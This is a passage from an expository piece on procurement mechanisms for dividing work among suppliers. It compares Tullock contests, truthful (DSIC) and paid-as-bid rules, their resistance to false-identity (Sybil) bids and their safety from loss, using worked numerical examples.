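A unique PNE exists if at least two suppliers have costs below B. Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2025), in *Tullock Contests in the Wild*, explain that the equilibrium shares maximize a single function for all the suppliers together, which has only one maximum. They add that a buyer who knows the costs can set the reward to attract a chosen number of suppliers. A larger budget makes the shares more equal. In the example, a budget of 2.20 produces shares of 86 and 14 percent for a net payment of 2.03, while a budget of 10 produces shares of 53 and 47 percent for a net payment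 of 5.76.

The budget also limits the loss of efficiency. A known result about Tullock contests guarantees that the average of B − cᵢ, weighted by the shares, is at least three-quarters of its highest possible value, B − c_min, where c_min is the lowest cost. The price of anarchy is therefore at most

(B/c_min + 3)/4

This is 1.50 in the example, and the social cost approaches it as the number of suppliers with a cost of 2 grows. Suppliers with costs above B stay out, so one extremely expensive supplier cannot make the outcome much worse, as it can in the paid-as-bid mechanism.

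The net payment of 2.33 assumes that the buyer keeps the bids. In the 2025 version, the protocol destroys them if anyone can take part as a buyer or a supplier. This prevents a buyer from entering its own contest with a large false bid, winning back the reward and keeping its rivals' bids. With the bids destroyed, the buyer's cost in the example is 3.

The idea for the contest came from Succinct, which runs a marketplace for proofs that a computation was done correctly. Succinct's *Market Structure* describes such a contest as a way to keep several suppliers active with some loss of efficiency, but also allows for a simple reverse auction. Succinct's *Proof Contests* walks through an example of the auction in which two suppliers bid 60 and 70 tokens, and the lower bidder gets the whole job for 60. Suppliers must also deposit tokens, which they lose if they win and fail to deliver.

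### False identities

The α-proportional rule gives suppliers a strong reason to use false identities, or Sybils. Under truthful bidding with costs of 1 and 2, supplier 2 could raise its share from 6 to 11 percent and its profit from 0.041 to 0.077 by entering twice with a bid of 2 each time. With enough names, it could take nearly the whole job at almost any price, unless the buyer capped the bids. The paid-as-bid version has the same weakness. There, a second bid of 3.34 would raise supplier 2's share from 38 to 55 percent.

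In the contest, a supplier's share and payment depend only on the sum of its bids. Two bids of 0.11 have the same effect as one bid of 0.22, so a supplier gains nothing by bidding under false names.

A different truthful rule for dividing the work would not solve the problem. In *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024) prove that among mechanisms that treat bidders alike, always assign everything and never charge a bidder who places no value on the item, only the second-price auction is both DSIC and Sybil-proof. Their model is for selling, but it also allows values with an upper limit, so the earlier translation from buying to selling extends the result to procurement with a bid ceiling.

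In procurement terms, the main step of the proof is as follows. Suppose supplier 1 has a cost of 1, all its rivals have a cost of 2, and supplier 1 never gets more than 90 percent of the job, however many rivals there are. The rivals split the rest, at least 10 percent, equally. If supplier 1 also bids 2 under a false name, bringing the number of bids of 2 to n, the false bid wins at least 0.1/n of the job. The buyer pays at least 2 per unit for this work, which costs supplier 1 only 1 per unit, so supplier 1 makes a profit of at least 0.1/n on it.

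To deter this, the rules must reduce supplier 1's profit under its own name by at least 0.1/n when the nth bid of 2 arrives. Because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, these reductions would eventually exceed supplier 1's limited profit. Supplier 1's share must therefore approach 100 percent as the number of rivals grows. Pan and colleagues then show that the cheaper supplier must get the whole job even against a single rival.

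A buyer who wants to divide the work and also resist false names must therefore give up one of these conditions. The contest drops the requirement of dominant strategies. Another option is to require only that false names do not raise a supplier's expected profit, given a shared distribution of costs. Pan and colleagues construct such a mechanism. In the procurement version, with three suppliers whose costs are uniform on [10, 20], if at least two suppliers bid at or below a threshold of 13.33, the buyer chooses one of them at random and pays it 13.33. Otherwise, the buyer runs a second-price auction. With four bids, the threshold falls to 12.50.

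Truthful bidding is still dominant in this mechanism, but bidding under a single name is not. Suppose the costs are 10, 12.60 and 15. The two cheaper suppliers each have a half chance of being paid 13.33, so the cheapest expects to earn 1.67. If it knew its rivals' costs, it could add a false bid of 20 to lower the threshold to 12.50. It would then be the only supplier below the threshold and would win at 12.60, earning 2.60. A supplier that knows only the distribution of costs does not gain on average from false bids. Pan and colleagues conclude that the equivalence between Bayesian and dominant-strategy mechanisms, which holds for independent private costs, fails when bidders can use false identities.

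### Comparing the mechanisms

| Mechanism, with costs of 1 and 2 | Suppliers need to know | Shares | Social cost | Buyer pays | Resists false identities | Safe from loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | Own cost | 100%, 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 | Yes | Yes |
| DSIC, α = 4 | Own cost | 94%, 6% | 1.06 | 2.33 | No | Yes |
| Paid-as-bid, α = 4 | All costs | 62%, 38% | 1.38 | 3.10 | No | Yes |
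| Tullock contest, B = 3 | All costs | 67%, 33% | 1.33 | 2.33 | Yes | No |

A mechanism is ex-post safe, or "safe from loss", if a supplier can take part without risking a loss. The contest is not ex-post safe, because every positive bid can lead to a loss. If supplier 1 mistakenly bid 1 instead of 0.44, supplier 2 would get only 18 percent of the job and lose 0.04. The risk is greater if the buyer picks one winner at random, because the losers then forfeit their bids and get no work. Garimidi and colleagues do not know whether any mechanism can divide the work, resist false identities and be ex-post safe.

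Paid-as-bid payments are simpler than DSIC payments, but they make a supplier's best bid depend on its rivals' bids. The contest's formulas are also short, but a supplier has to predict the total of the other bids and can lose money if it predicts badly. For this reason, a buyer who can verify identities may prefer the paid-as-bid mechanism, while an anonymous market may need the contest.

Garimidi and colleagues warn that the mechanisms are not directly comparable, because the DSIC mechanism assumes private costs and the other two assume known costs. The payments in the table are also for different divisions of the work, so they do not show that truthful bidding is cheaper than paying suppliers their bids. If the buyer raised α to about 36 in the paid-as-bid mechanism, the bids would fall to about 1.91 and 2.06. The shares would then be 94 and 6 percent, as in the DSIC mechanism, but the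 buyer would pay 1.92 instead of 2.33. The shares match at this α only for costs of 1 and 2, and a buyer who did not know the costs could not choose α this way.

The contest allows a closer comparison. With two suppliers and a budget of 3, its equilibrium gives supplier 1 a share of

(3 − c₁) / (6 − c₁ − c₂)

for any two costs below 3. This share falls as supplier 1's cost rises. The buyer could therefore ask for the costs, divide the work by the same formula and use the payments from Myerson's lemma. With costs of 1 and 2, it would pay about 2.42, compared with 2.33 in the contest. In this example, making truthful bidding dominant adds only 0.09 to the payment for the same division of work. It also makes the mechanism safe for suppliers, but by Pan and colleagues' theorem it removes the resistance to false identities.

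The paid-as-bid division has no truthful version unless the buyer caps bids. With two suppliers and an α of 4, each supplier gets more than a quarter of the job however high its cost. The area under its share curve is therefore infinite, so no truthful payments can guarantee that suppliers never take a loss. A buyer who relies on a PNE can use this division because the suppliers' knowledge of one another limits their bids, so the division does not have to deter a supplier from greatly exaggerating its cost.

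These calculations assume that suppliers with known costs reach the equilibrium, and Garimidi and colleagues do not model the repeated bidding that is supposed to lead them there. They also leave open the Bayes–Nash case, and analysing it would allow a comparison in which costs are private throughout. Palazzotto and Cristi analyse that case for first-price procurement, but only when a single supplier does the whole job.
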